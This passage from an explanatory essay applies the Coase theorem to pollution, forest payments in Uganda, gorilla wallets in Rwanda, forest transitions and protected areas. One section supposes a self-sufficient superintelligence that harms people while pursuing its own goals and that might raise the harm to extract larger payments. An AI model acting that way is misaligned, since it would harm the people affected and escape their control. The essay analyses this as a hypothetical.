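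The herd is the same size under both rules, but the farmer is much better off under the first. He receives $3 a year for his lost crops under that rule, while under the second he bears the loss and also pays the rancher at least $2.50.

Economists call the general claim the Coase theorem. If bargaining costs nothing and the law is clear about who holds the right, the two sides will agree on the arrangement that produces the most value, no matter which side holds the right. Coase used costless bargaining as a starting point and knew that real bargaining is often expensive.

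Coase also objected to the usual question in such cases, how to restrain the party that does the harm. Restraining the cattle harms the rancher, so he thought the question should be which harm is more serious. Sometimes the most valuable arrangement is for the victim to leave. In another of his examples, a farmer makes $2 a year from a piece of land until cattle start destroying $3 of the crop each year. A rancher who has to pay for the damage will offer the farmer between $2 and $3 a year to stop planting. If the rancher owes nothing, the farmer may stop planting anyway, because he now loses $1 a year on the land, but he gets nothing for leaving.

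Like most economists, Coase leaves out what animals themselves lose. In his example of a factory that pollutes a stream and kills the fish, he asks only whether the fish are worth more than the product the pollution makes possible.

### A victim with too little money

Suppose a mine's waste causes 150 a year in harm to a village downstream, and a filter would cost the mine 40. If the villagers have a right to clean water, the mine must install the filter or pay them at least 150 to put up with the pollution, so it installs the filter.

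If the mine has a right to pollute, the villagers can offer to pay for the filter. They would gain 110 by spending 40. But if they have only 10 between them, the mine has no reason to accept their offer, and the pollution continues even though the harm and the cost of preventing it are the same as if the villagers could pay.

Coase came close to this problem when he noted that the farmer would pay the rancher only if he could still earn enough to keep farming. But the farmer's losses are in money. If clean water would let the villagers sell 150 more fish, they might borrow 40 and repay it from the sales. If the pollution makes their children ill instead, a filter may help them just as much but produce no income to repay a lender.

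Economists distinguish the most someone would pay for a thing (willingness to pay) from the least they would take to give it up (willingness to accept). For the villagers' clean water, willingness to pay is 10 and willingness to accept is 150. Poverty explains the gap in this case, although people also tend to ask more for something they already have than they would pay to get it.

A defender of the theorem could reply that the pollution is efficient if the villagers have only 10, because no deal would make both sides better off. That reply is consistent, but it means the efficient result depends on who holds the right. It also makes efficiency a poor measure of how much anyone suffers. A planner who measured the harm by willingness to pay would record it as 10 and advise against spending 40 on a filter.

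Elephants that drink from the same river have no money at all, so on that measure the mine does them no harm.

### Silent victims, threats and broken promises

Even victims with enough money may fail to make a deal. Suppose the figures for the mine are in thousands of dollars and 1,000 families share the harm equally. Each family loses $150 a year, and $40 from each would pay for the filter. But a family that keeps its $40 still gets clean water if the others pay. If many families wait for their neighbours to pay, the mine never receives an offer worth accepting.

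Someone also has to test the water, call meetings and hire a lawyer. If this work costs more than $110,000 a year, the deal isn't worth making even if every family contributes. Elephants and people not yet born can't make an offer.

A willingness to pay can also attract threats. Coase noticed that the rancher might enlarge his herd to get a bigger payment for reducing it. If the farmer expects three steers, he will pay up to $3 to have only two. If he expects four, he will pay up to $6 to have only two. He won't pay more because a fence would prevent all the damage for $9 a year, and the two remaining steers would still destroy $3 of crops.

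Coase regarded such manoeuvres as preliminaries to a bargain and thought they did not affect the final size of the herd. He may be right about the herd, but the farmer can end up paying twice as much. The threat also turns a side effect into a form of expropriation. The rancher only wants the fourth steer to get money out of the farmer, so his plan now depends on the farmer being there.

Victims with a right to compensation can use the same tactic. Coase describes a strip of land where growing a crop costs $11 and the crop sells for $10, so normally nobody would plant it. But if the rancher has to pay for whatever his cattle eat there, the farmer can plant the strip and then ask the rancher for money to stop planting it.

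The villagers also need to know that the mine will keep the filter running after they have paid. A court can usually hold a mining company to its contract, but it is much harder to hold a government to one. *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu, 2003) centres on this problem. Suppose a ruler's policies make the whole country poorer. In theory, his subjects could pay him to adopt better ones, and everybody would gain. But if he keeps his power, he can take the money and go back to the old policies, and if he gives up his power first, his subjects can refuse to pay. Both sides can foresee this, so the bad policies may continue.

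A laboratory experiment, *The Political Coase Theorem*, supports the argument. Groups reached better outcomes when the players had more ways to commit themselves, even if some players had more ways than others. But in a laboratory the experimenters enforce the commitments, and a ruler's subjects have no such enforcer.

Paying in instalments can solve part of the problem. If the villagers test the water each year and pay only if it is clean, the mine loses future income by switching the filter off. This works only if the mine's owners care about future income and the villagers will still have money next year.

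### Bribing a superintelligence that needs nothing

In his conclusion, Thompson turns from a superintelligence that wants people's zinc to a self-sufficient one that has little reason to steal but does people great harm while pursuing its own goals. Citing Coase, he suggests that people might bribe it to do less harm, as long as the deal is easy enough to define and enforce. He thinks this works even for very large harms, because people with more to lose have more reason to find a way to pay.

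A larger harm gives people more reason to pay to prevent it, but it doesn't give them more money. If the mine's damage rises from 150 to 1,500, villagers with 10 still can't afford a filter that costs 40. They may have less to offer if the waste kills the fish they used to sell.

The size of the harm also makes no difference to whether the superintelligence accepts. Leaving aside the cost of making the deal, it accepts only if

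V ≥ C

where

- V is the value to the superintelligence of what people offer;
- C is the cost to it of reducing the harm.

Suppose people offer factories that are worth 1,000 to them. If the system could build equally useful ones for 5, the offer is worth at most 5 to it. It might accept the offer in exchange for moving a warehouse at a cost of 1, but not for giving up a project worth 40. V shrinks as the system becomes more self-sufficient, and it is zero if the system has no use for anything people own.

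Thompson's argument is therefore most convincing for harms the system can avoid by giving up almost nothing. There may be many of these, since someone who doesn't care about a side effect has no reason to look for an easy way to prevent it. People could look for one themselves and offer the system a small payment to adopt it. The argument is much less convincing for something like a Dyson shell, where sparing people means giving up sunlight that the system wants.

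If people do own something valuable, the system might take it. One option, drawn from Thompson's credit game, is to offer work they haven't done yet, because nobody can steal that. But a self-sufficient system has little need for their work, which makes it one of the least attractive payments they could offer.

Thompson's other condition is enforcement, which is difficult if the system is too powerful for anyone to punish. People could again pay in instalments, but a system that learned how much they would pay for less pollution might plan to pollute more, like the rancher with his fourth steer.

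People have better options while they can still punish the system. Thompson treats pollution as similar to stealing the resource it damages, and says sanctions can discourage it. Pollution may even be easier to deter than theft. A thief gains whatever he steals, but the mine gains only the 40 it saves by not installing a filter, so an expected fine of just over 40 is enough to stop it from doing 150 of harm.

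### Paying forest owners in Uganda

When victims can't pay, others may pay on their behalf. A land trust, for instance, is a charity that buys land, or the right to develop it, to keep it as it is. A landholder who would gain $80 a year by clearing a hectare of forest should be willing to sell the right to clear it for the equivalent of $80 a year. The trust has to raise this money from donors, each of whom would enjoy the forest just as much if someone else paid.

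Governments and charities also pay owners directly to keep their trees. The main risk is paying an owner for a forest she never meant to cut down. *Cash for carbon* (Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial that tested for this in western Uganda, where deforestation was among the fastest in the world.

The trial covered 121 villages and 1,099 forest owners. A Ugandan charity, the Chimpanzee Sanctuary and Wildlife Conservation Trust, ran the programme from 2011 to 2013 in 60 of the villages, chosen by public lotteries. An owner who joined had to enrol all her primary forest. She then received 70,000 Ugandan shillings, or $28, per hectare at the end of each year if she hadn't cleared any of it. Monitors made spot checks. The average owner had 2 hectares, so she could earn $56 a year, about 5 per cent of average household income.

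Jayachandran and colleagues measured tree cover with satellite images detailed enough to show single large trees. About a year and a half into the programme, villages with payments had lost 4.2 per cent of their tree cover, compared with 9.1 per cent in villages without payments. The difference was about 5.5 hectares per village, though the likely range runs from less than 1 hectare to more than 10.

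Only 32 per cent of eligible owners joined. Most of the others didn't know about the programme, didn't understand it or found it hard to enrol, and some feared it was a trick to take their land. Of those who joined, 88 per cent kept their forest. The payments worked partly because many of the owners who joined would otherwise have cut down trees. The researchers calculated that the programme would have saved no forest if it had enrolled the same number of owners but only those least likely to cut trees.

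Jayachandran and colleagues found no sign that owners had moved their cutting to nearby land, though they couldn't rule out extra clearing elsewhere in the country. Owners often let poorer neighbours collect firewood in their forests, but the scheme led owners in the villages with payments to restrict this. The neighbours probably lost out, and the programme did not compensate them.

The programme cost $0.46, including administration, for each metric ton of carbon dioxide whose release it delayed. The researchers valued the delay at $1.11, 2.4 times the cost, assuming that owners would catch up on postponed clearing within four years. If owners caught up at once, the programme would have cost more than it was worth.

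These sums include only the value of carbon, not of the chimpanzees that are losing the region's forests to farming and logging. The payments protected the chimpanzees' habitat because people wanted the same trees for the carbon they store, much as frogs can benefit from land that a landholder keeps for elephants.

The owners started clearing again when the payments stopped. The World Bank's *Evaluating the permanence of forest conservation following the end of payments* (2018) examined satellite images from December 2016, three years after the last payments. Former participants were cutting trees slightly more slowly than owners in the other villages, so the forest they had saved was still standing, and the estimated benefit rose to about 15 times the cost. *Payment for environmental services to reduce deforestation* (2023), which compared 268 owners in the same area, found that the programme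 no longer affected clearing four years after it ended, but the earlier gains remained.

Some economists worry that paying people to protect nature makes them less willing to do it for free. *Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior* (Vorlaufer et al., 2023) found no evidence of this in Uganda after a payment programme had ended.

Such payments last only as long as someone funds them. The World Bank notes that Mexico cut the budget of its forest programme from more than $50 million in 2016 to less than $16 million in 2017. The area that owners enrolled or renewed fell from almost 600,000 hectares a year to less than 170,000.

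A new scheme in Botswana pays for the presence of animals instead of trees. According to Mongabay's *Payment scheme in Botswana pays communities to coexist with wildlife* (2026), residents of two communities near the Okavango Delta have put up cameras around their villages and earn money from photographs of elephants, lions and other animals that might raid gardens or kill livestock. This gives a farmer some reason to tolerate the elephants that eat his maize, because they can earn him money only while they are alive. The payments may not be enough if one night's raid costs him more than the photographs bring in.

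### Property and money for animals

In all these schemes, the money belongs to people, who can spend it on something else. Some writers want animals to own property themselves. The law professor Karen Bradshaw proposed in *Wildlife as Property Owners* (2020) that wild animals should own land through trusts, with human trustees managing it for the animals' benefit.

A legal right to clean water would help the elephants by the polluted river more than a small sum of money. A trustee with 10 in the bank can't buy the mine a filter, but if the trust owns the right, the trustee can refuse to let the mine pollute the water. The elephants would still depend on people. A trustee might sell the right too cheaply, a government could take it away, and the elephants couldn't complain if the trustee misunderstood what they needed.

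Ledgard and Meijaard (2021) proposed giving endangered animals money. Each animal would have a digital identity and a digital wallet, and would spend the money on its own protection. They suggested starting with great apes. Tourists pay to see living gorillas in Rwanda, which Ledgard and Meijaard overlook when they say that the only economic value of such animals at present is the price of their body parts.

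Tehanu, an organisation led by Ledgard, first tried the idea in Rwanda. In August 2024, a family of mountain gorillas in Volcanoes National Park received an identity and a wallet, according to Fanpage.it's *In Ruanda i gorilla hanno un conto bancario*. Tehanu acts as trustee. It uses AI to work out what the gorillas need, then pays people nearby through their phones to provide it, for example by collecting data on their health or guarding them against poachers. Finextra's *Creating green jobs through biodiversity conservation* describes a prototype called Know Your Gorilla, which uses machine learning to identify the animals.

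The gorillas don't choose what to buy, and most of the money ends up with people. Supporters say so openly. The Namibian's *Interspecies Money Is Here* argues that it has to be this way, "because if it does not work for people, it will not work for animals". In practice, the wallet resembles a charitable fund in a gorilla's name. A separate account for each animal or family may make it easier to see where donations go, but the money still has to come from donors.

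Tehanu has valued Rwanda's gorillas at nearly $1.4 billion, about a tenth of the country's yearly output. This figure is like the 150 of harm in the mine example because it estimates what people would lose without the gorillas, not how much money is in the wallets.

The results reported so far mostly concern the payments. Finextra's *Tehanu completes world's first interspecies money transfer* reports that the system can pay people after they carry out tasks for the gorillas. The pilot's early results encouraged Gilman and Rusagara (2024) to discuss extending it to 100 species by 2030.

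It is harder to tell whether the gorillas are better off. Fanpage.it reports that their numbers in Rwanda had been growing by 3 per cent a year, and people were protecting them long before the gorillas had wallets. According to an opinion article on allAfrica (2026), Rwanda has named 438 gorillas at its yearly ceremony for newborns since 2005. So further growth would not show that the wallets work. Tehanu could find out more by giving wallets to some gorilla families and not others, then comparing how many animals in each group are born, fall ill or get caught in snares.

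## Whether richer societies spare more forest

Rwanda's gorillas have a trustee and an account, but the survival of most forest animals depends on how much land people choose to clear. Many rich countries have been gaining forest for decades. Between 1948 and 1980, forest cover fell by an average of 6 per cent in developing countries, while forest area rose by 3 per cent in developed ones, according to CIFOR's *Will economic development bring back tropical forests?* Some analysts therefore argued that tropical countries would also stop losing forest once they were rich enough.

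If richer societies spared more forest because they could better afford to, that would be good news for wildlife, but it would mean much less if they had lost interest in the land or started buying food and timber from other countries' forests.

### Why forests come back

In 1992, the geographer A. S. Mather described the forest transition, a country's shift from net loss to net gain of forest area. *Seeing the Trees in the World's Forests*, a 2020 concept paper, describes the resulting graph of forest area over time as a V.

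Rudel, Coomes and colleagues (2005), in *Forest transitions*, identified two routes to forest recovery, which sometimes overlap. In some places, economic growth creates jobs that draw farmers off the land, and trees grow back on their old fields. In others, wood becomes scarce, so governments and landowners plant trees.

Suppose a steep field yields crops worth $300 a year and takes 20 days to work. When labour costs $13 a day, the field earns a profit of $40. If a factory opens nearby and wages rise to $15, the profit disappears, and the owner lets the field go back to trees. A flat field that yields $600 for the same work still earns a profit of $300, so its owner keeps farming. A wood shortage could also return the steep field to trees, even if wages stayed at $13. If trees there would earn $50 a year, the owner would do better to plant them than to grow crops for $40.

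Mather and Needle (1998), in *The forest transition*, put more weight on what farmers learn about their land. As farmers find out which fields are best, they concentrate production there and abandon a larger area of poor land. Forest therefore tends to return to hills and thin soils, which does little for animals that once lived on the best farmland.

Forest had shrunk to about 15 per cent of Switzerland by the mid-nineteenth century but covered almost 30 per cent by 2000, according to Mather and Fairbairn in *From Floods to Reforestation*. Floods, which many people blamed on bare mountain slopes, led to an 1876 federal law restricting clearing in the Alps. Railways were also bringing in coal and cheap foreign grain, so the Swiss had less need to cut firewood or plough steep land. Mather and Fairbairn concluded that a crisis triggered the recovery, which succeeded because other conditions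 already allowed forests to expand. The Swiss wanted protection from floods, and any benefit to forest animals was a side effect.

New forest may also be poor habitat. Rudel and colleagues wrote that forest transitions "do little to conserve biodiversity", although they store carbon and protect soil. A country that clears 100 hectares of rainforest and plants 120 hectares of eucalyptus records a net gain of 20 hectares. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO, 2025) reports that naturally regenerating forest shrank by 324 million hectares worldwide between 1990 and 2025, while planted forest expanded in every region.

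### Income and the rate of clearing

The environmental Kuznets curve is the hypothesis that environmental damage first rises and then falls as income grows. It is named after the economist Simon Kuznets, who in the 1950s suggested a similar pattern for inequality. For forests, the idea is that early growth brings roads, chainsaws and buyers for crops, and that later growth moves people into other work and gives governments more money to protect forests.

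Researchers usually test the idea with a regression, a statistical method that fits an equation to data. A simple version is

D = a + bY + cY²

where

- D is the percentage of its forest that a country loses each year;
- Y is its income per person, here in thousands of dollars;
- a, b and c are numbers that the regression estimates.

The curve has the expected shape if b is positive and c is negative. Deforestation peaks where a little more income makes no difference to D. At that point b + 2cY = 0, so the turning point is Y = −b/(2c).

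Suppose a is 0, b is 0.3 and c is −0.025. The turning point is 0.3/0.05 = 6, or $6,000 per person, where the country loses 0.9 per cent of its forest a year. But D doesn't reach zero until income is $12,000, so the forest keeps shrinking long after the turning point. If income rises evenly from $6,000 to $12,000 over 25 years, the country loses about 14 per cent of the forest it had at the turning point.

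Small changes in the estimates can also move the turning point a long way. If c is −0.015 instead of −0.025, deforestation peaks at $10,000 and ends at $20,000.

Cropper and Griffiths found a curve of this kind for Africa and Latin America in 1994, with turning points of around $5,000. Most countries in both regions were poorer than that, so the data included little of the falling half of the curve. In 1999 Koop and Tole found little support for a common curve once they allowed the relationship to differ between countries. *Interaction effects between economic development and forest cover determine deforestation rates* cites both studies and describes support for the theory as "equivocal at best". In other studies it cites, whether the curve appeared depended on which other variables the researchers included.

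In *Is the Environmental Kuznets Curve for deforestation a threatened theory?*, Choumert, Combes Motel and Dakpo (2013) combined 547 estimates from 69 studies to examine how the choice of countries, deforestation measure, statistical method and control variables affected the chance of finding a curve. Early work tended to support the curve, but this changed after 2001. The estimates are not independent, because each study contributed about eight on average and many used the same FAO data.

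These choices matter because a study that compares rich and poor countries in a single year may treat Europe's low deforestation as an effect of wealth, when Europeans had cleared much of their best land centuries earlier. The data can also partly assume the relationship being tested. For its 1990 assessment, FAO estimated forest loss in many tropical countries with a model that used population density, so a study of population and forest using those estimates could partly reproduce FAO's assumptions.

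*Forest resources of nations in relation to human well-being* (2018) found that countries with higher scores on the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, tended to have more favourable trends in the volume of wood in their forests. This supports the idea that development and forest recovery go together, but a plantation can increase the volume of wood without bringing back many animals.

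Income also changes too slowly to explain sudden swings in clearing. Global Forest Watch, a satellite monitoring platform run by the World Resources Institute, reports that Brazil's loss of tropical primary forest, meaning mature natural rainforest, fell by 42 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Average income hardly changed that year. Brazil and the Democratic Republic of the Congo each lost about 0.5 per cent of their primary forest in 2025, although Brazilians are on average more than ten times richer. The two countries could still be on opposite sides of the same curve, but people clear forest for different reasons in each. Most loss in Congo comes from small farmers who clear a plot, grow food for a while and move on, while most in Brazil comes from permanent agriculture, largely soy and cattle.

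### Forest cleared for foreign buyers

A country can gain forest by importing what it used to produce. This is leakage, like the dolphin deaths that moved to foreign tuna boats when US rules became stricter.

In a 2010 study, Meyfroidt, Rudel and Lambin examined seven developing countries that had recently started to gain forest. They used trade records to estimate how much foreign land the countries' imports required and how much of their own land produced exports. Changes in the wood trade alone offset 74 per cent of the reforested area. Including farming reduced the offset to 22 per cent, because the countries exported more farm products than they imported, but it rose to 52 per cent in the last five years of the study. On these figures, the countries were still reducing the total pressure on forests, but by a shrinking amount.

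In *Deforestation displaced* (2019), Pendrill, Persson and colleagues attributed tropical and subtropical deforestation between 2005 and 2013 to crops, pasture and tree plantations, then followed the products through international trade. Foreign demand accounted for 26 per cent of this deforestation, and most of that demand came from countries whose own deforestation was slowing or whose forests were expanding. The deforestation caused by these imports offset about a third of the forest gains in countries that had passed through a forest transition.

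Some clearing does more harm to wildlife than the number of hectares would suggest. Wiebe and Wilcove (2025) therefore estimated how much habitat more than 7,500 species of forest birds, mammals and reptiles lost between 2001 and 2015, and which countries' consumption was responsible. Their main results appear in Mongabay's *Rich nations fuel global biodiversity loss at disproportionate scale, study finds* (2025):

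- Consumption in 24 high-income countries caused 13 per cent of the world's forest habitat loss through clearing abroad.
- These countries caused 15 times as much habitat loss abroad as at home.
- Of 404 critically endangered species, 95 per cent lost habitat, and consumption in the 24 countries accounted for one-sixth of that loss.

The ratio of 15 to 1 is high partly because rich countries had little clearing left to do at home. In the same results, 87 per cent of the habitat loss comes from other causes, including demand in the tropical countries themselves.

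Wiebe suggested that vanilla exports might help explain the large losses in Madagascar. Dominic Martin and colleagues disputed this in *Nature*, arguing that most forest loss there comes from families clearing land to grow rice. According to Wyss Academy's *Getting the diagnosis right* (2026), farmers grow vanilla only in the northeast, often under tree cover, while the species in question live throughout the eastern forests. Campaigning against vanilla could therefore hurt farmers without saving much forest. *Nature* also published a reply to the critique (2026).

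Trade matters more for some crops than for others. *Oil crop supply chains drive rising global biodiversity loss* estimates that 54 per cent of the damage to biodiversity from oil crops in 2020 happened outside the countries that consumed them. The share was 77 per cent for China, 79 per cent for the European Union and 86 per cent for North America. By contrast, *Quantifying and categorising national extinction-risk footprints* examined all consumption in 188 countries and found that domestic consumption was the largest contributor to the extinction-risk footprint in 96 of them.

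Conservation can cause leakage too. In work the University of Cambridge described in 2025, researchers estimated the effects of returning farmland to nature. If this happened in Britain, farmers in Australia, Germany, Italy and Ukraine would produce more to replace the lost crops. Those countries have more species than Britain, so the damage there could be five times the benefit in Britain. Returning Brazilian soy land to nature could bring a local benefit about five times the harm in countries such as Argentina and the United States.

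Leakage also limits how far today's poor countries can follow the rich ones. Swiss farmers could abandon steep fields while trains brought grain from abroad, but the world as a whole cannot import grain.

### How much forest the world is losing

Worldwide totals avoid this problem because they include clearing wherever it happens. The main figures come from the FAO, which compiles reports from governments, and from the University of Maryland's satellite data.

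| Measure | Latest figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Deforestation (FAO) | 10.9 million hectares a year, 2015–2025 | 17.6 million a year in the 1990s |
| Net forest loss (FAO) | 4.12 million hectares a year, 2015–2025 | 10.7 million a year in the 1990s |
| Tropical primary forest loss (satellite) | 4.3 million hectares in 2025 | 36 per cent below 2024 |
| Tree cover loss (satellite) | 25.5 million hectares in 2025 | 14 per cent below 2024 |

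Net loss is deforestation minus new forest. New forest added about 6.8 million hectares a year in the latest decade, almost the same as in the 1990s, so net loss fell because people cleared less. But net loss has risen recently, which the ten-year average doesn't show. Our World in Data's *Track how forests are changing around the world* uses the same FAO data to put net loss at around 5 million hectares a year for 2020–2025, mainly because of deforestation in Brazil.

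South America lost 4.1 million hectares of forest a year between 2015 and 2025 and Africa lost nearly 3 million, according to Down To Earth's *Fuelwood demand emerges as major driver of global forest loss*. Their combined loss is far more than the global net loss because forests expanded elsewhere. A pine plantation in Asia can offset a lost rainforest in the global figure, though it does not replace the habitat that the rainforest's animals lost.

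The satellite figure for tropical primary forest loss is therefore more useful for judging what happens to wildlife. Loss fell sharply in 2025 after record fire losses in 2024, but it was still 46 per cent higher than a decade earlier. Loss from causes other than fire, which includes most deliberate clearing, fell by 23 per cent to its lowest level in ten years, according to Mongabay's *Tropical forest loss falls in 2025 but world still off track* (2026).

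When a tree plantation is harvested and replanted, satellites record a loss of tree cover, but FAO doesn't count it as deforestation because the land remains in forestry. Two satellite systems can also give different results for the same forest. Global Forest Watch (2026) reports that non-fire loss of primary forest in the Brazilian Amazon fell by 41 per cent in the Maryland data, while deforestation fell by 12 per cent in Brazil's official system.

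Timing is a more likely reason for the gap than the official system's exclusion of clearings smaller than 6.25 hectares. Brazil's official year ended in July 2025, while the Maryland data ran to December. The size limit explains little of the gap, because the Maryland data show a 39 per cent fall even for larger patches. Unlike the Maryland data, the official system also counts only land that people have cleared completely.

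### Abandoned land and land people still want

Much of the regrowth in rich countries happened because farming the land was no longer profitable. The owner of the steep field lost nothing by letting the trees return, so we can infer little from his choice about what he would do with land he still wanted. The flat field, which still earned $300, remained farmland.

A rise in crop prices can distinguish restraint from abandonment. If the price of the steep field's crops rose from $300 to $400, an owner who had merely abandoned the field would clear it again. If a rule protected the forest, obeying it would now cost him up to $100 a year, and the trees would survive only if he obeyed. Until the price rises, animals may do equally well in a protected forest and in one that grew on abandoned land.

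Some governments have protected forest that people still wanted to cut. Thailand banned logging in its natural forests in 1989, and China began banning it across large areas in 1998, both after deadly floods. Loggers lost work and governments lost income. As in Switzerland, the main purpose was to protect people. Buyers replaced some of the lost timber with imports, which shifted some of the logging to forests abroad.

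Brazil is a stronger case because ranchers and soy farmers still want land in the Amazon. In 2004 the government started a plan to coordinate its agencies against deforestation. Clearing fell from about 27,800 square kilometres that year to about 4,600 in 2012. Lower prices for beef and soy may explain some of the early decline, but clearing continued to fall after prices recovered.

Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2023) used cloud cover to separate the effect of enforcement on deforestation from other causes. Brazil sends inspectors to places where satellites detect new clearings. Clouds block the satellites' view, so cloudier places get fewer inspections for a reason that has little to do with how much anyone wants the land. After accounting for the weather's direct effects, the researchers found that enforcement reduced deforestation, with no sign that it had pushed the clearing into neighbouring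 areas.

Some people held back from clearing forest because the government had decided to stop them. A rancher who fears a fine may want to clear the forest as much as before. Holding back also cost Brazil less than it might seem, because farmers could expand soy production onto pasture that was already cleared.

Enforcement later weakened, and clearing rose to about 13,000 square kilometres in 2021. President Lula relaunched the plan after taking office in 2023. According to Global Forest Watch, the federal environmental agency issued 81 per cent more violation notices and 63 per cent more fines in 2023–2025 than in the previous three years. Deforestation has fallen since then, which fits the earlier evidence, although the timing alone can't establish how much of the fall the fines caused.

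Governments also make exceptions for projects they want. Indonesia has a permanent moratorium on new permits in primary forests and peatlands, and it still loses far less forest each year than it did in the mid-2010s. But losses rose by 14 per cent in 2025, partly because land was cleared for a government food programme in South Papua and nickel mining expanded.

Companies have also restrained themselves. Under Brazil's soy moratorium, traders agreed not to buy soy from deforested parts of the Amazon. Rondônia, Maranhão and Mato Grosso have since removed tax incentives for companies that take part, and in early 2026 major traders announced plans to withdraw. If they withdraw, farmers who can clear land without being fined will find it easier to sell what they grow there.

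## Which places have been set aside, from Yellowstone to the 30 per cent target

A protected area is land or sea legally reserved for conservation. It is harder to undo than a voluntary agreement, which soy traders can leave when it stops suiting them, because a government usually has to change the law first. Governments have now protected more than a sixth of the world's land. Many early reserves had little to do with wildlife, and most countries have favoured land that few people wanted to farm.

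### Geysers, railways and hunting grounds

In October 1871 an agent of Jay Cooke, the banker financing the Northern Pacific Railroad, wrote to Ferdinand Hayden, a geologist who had just surveyed the Yellowstone country. The agent passed on a congressman's suggestion that Congress reserve the geyser basin as a public park. Cooke planned to run the railroad not far to the north and hoped the geysers would attract passengers. Hayden took up the idea, and in March 1872 Congress set aside more than two million acres "for the benefit and enjoyment of the people".

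The legislators who created Yellowstone in 1872 were thinking mainly of the scenery. The law forbade "wanton destruction" of fish and game, but visitors could hunt for food until 1883. The railroad financier Jay Cooke gained nothing from the park, because his bank failed in 1873 and trains did not come near the geysers for another ten years.

Other early parks also served travellers and city people. In 1879 the government of New South Wales reserved land south of Sydney for recreation. Canada's park at Banff began as an 1885 reserve around hot springs beside the Canadian Pacific Railway.

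In Africa, settler and colonial governments cared more about animals, particularly those that Europeans hunted. Hunters had killed most of the large game in much of southern Africa by the 1890s, and the Transvaal created reserves at Pongola in 1894 and Sabi in 1898 so that numbers could recover. In 1900 the colonial powers signed a convention in London that called for more reserves and for reducing the number of lions, leopards and African wild dogs, because they preyed on game. Too few governments ratified the convention for it to take effect, but wardens in many reserves shot predators for decades. African people often lost the right to hunt in the reserves or to live there.

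Baldi, Texeira and colleagues (2017), in *Opportunities drive the global distribution of protected areas*, list the main reasons that governments have had for protecting land:

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| Keeping game for hunters | Białowieża Forest, Poland and Belarus, before 1541 |
| Securing timber, water or soil | Malleco National Reserve, Chile, 1907 |
| Protecting species | Virunga National Park, Congo, 1925 |
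| Marking a peaceful border | Waterton-Glacier Peace Park, Canada and United States, 1932 |
| Attracting tourists | Nikkō National Park, Japan, 1934 |
| Building national pride | Iguazú and Iguaçu National Parks, Argentina and Brazil, 1930s |
| Using land with little other value | Northeast Greenland National Park, 1974 |

Protecting species became a common reason for setting places aside only after about 1960. In most places set aside for other reasons, such as Switzerland's forests, any benefit to wild animals was largely a side effect.

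### The 30 per cent target

Since 1992 most governments have belonged to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main international agreement on preventing extinctions. In 2010 they agreed to protect 17 per cent of land and 10 per cent of the sea by 2020. In December 2022 they adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which raised the target to 30 per cent of each by 2030.

The official figures come from a database run by the United Nations and the IUCN. Protected Planet's *Discover the world's protected and conserved areas* gives coverage as of August 2026. The bottom row of the table comes from Together for the Ocean's *Protecting 30% of the planet by 2030 remains within reach* (2026), which adds up what governments have promised.

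| | Land and inland waters | Ocean |
|---|---|---|
| Protected areas | 17.36% | 9.81% |
| Protected areas and other conserved areas | 18.45% | 10.03% |
| Expected by 2030 if governments keep their promises | about 27% | about 12% |

"Other conserved areas" are places where the rules help wildlife even though that is not their main purpose, such as sacred sites or land that a water company keeps wild.

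The official figure for protected land may be far too low. Helen O'Neill and colleagues searched sample areas covering a tenth of the world's land for conserved places missing from the database, then used a model to extend the results to the rest. They estimated that 26.8 per cent of land already has some protection, at least on paper, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *We’re way closer to protecting 30% of the planet than we knew* (2026). Indigenous communities, private owners and local organisations manage many of the missing places, and identifying these places doesn't in itself protect any more animals.

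The conserved land is also unevenly spread. FIU News' *Nearly 27% of Earth's land is managed for conservation* reports that, even with the extra areas, 51 of the 173 ecological regions O'Neill's team examined have less than 10 per cent of their land protected. Polar and alpine regions have more than their share, while grasslands, deserts and temperate forests fall below 30 per cent.

Designating an area of sea as protected often changes little. Together for the Ocean's *The Ocean Protection Gap Report 2026* (2026) rates only 3.5 per cent of the ocean as effectively protected, about a third of the area that governments have designated.

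Governments reviewed their progress in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026 and warned that they would miss the 2030 targets unless they "rapidly accelerated" their efforts, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). They adopted a list of priorities, the Yerevan Pathway, that includes cutting subsidies that harm nature and giving poorer countries more help. Geo News' *Nations commit to get nature goals back on track* (2026) reports that France's environment minister told AFP the outcome was "not commensurate" with the crisis.

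The 30 per cent target applies to the world as a whole, so each government can hope that others will do more. More than 50 countries and territories already report protecting at least 30 per cent of their land, according to Campaign for Nature's *30x30 Global Assessment 2026* (2026). But Eco-Business' *Revealed* found that more than half of countries had not committed to protecting 30 per cent of land and sea in their national plans. Indonesia, which has the world's third-largest rainforest, gave no figure.

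### Land that nobody wanted

The historian Alfred Runte argued in *National Parks: The American Experience* (1979) that Congress created the early parks only where the land seemed to have no value for farming, mining or logging. He relied partly on what supporters of the parks told Congress. In 1864, when Congress was about to give Yosemite Valley to California as a park, Senator John Conness described it as "for all public purposes worthless". Hayden assured Congress that Yellowstone was too high and frosty to farm, and that its volcanic rocks were unlikely to hold valuable minerals.

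Runte also cited cases where Congress stopped protecting park land that turned out to be useful. In 1905 Congress removed more than 500 square miles from Yosemite National Park, much of it forest and mining claims. In 1913 it let San Francisco dam the park's Hetch Hetchy Valley for water.

His critics replied in the *Journal of Forest History* in 1983. Richard Sellars, a historian at the National Park Service, argued that tourism was an economic use, so Congress was choosing between competing values rather than giving away worthless land. The railways' interest in Yellowstone supports his argument. The speeches are also weak evidence, because senators who wanted a park had good reason to tell their colleagues that it would cost them nothing.

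Both sides can be right if "worthless" means worth little to farmers, miners and loggers. Tourists could enjoy Yellowstone without farmers losing cropland. The claim fits later parks less well. Congress created Redwood National Park in 1968 on land with some of the most valuable timber in the country, and paid timber companies hundreds of millions of dollars for it.

In *High and Far*, Joppa and Pfaff (2009) tested whether the same pattern holds worldwide. They divided each of 147 countries into one-kilometre squares and asked which features of a square predicted whether it was in a protected area. If a government had chosen sites typical of its country, neither slope nor distance from a road would predict protection. The table leaves out countries where a feature made no clear difference.

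| Feature of the land | Countries that favour it | Countries that avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Steep slopes | 107 | 25 |
| High ground | 88 | 52 |
| Distance from roads | 108 | 26 |
| Distance from cities | 107 | 33 |
| Poor land for crops | 76 | 56 |
| Regions with many species | 50 | 80 |

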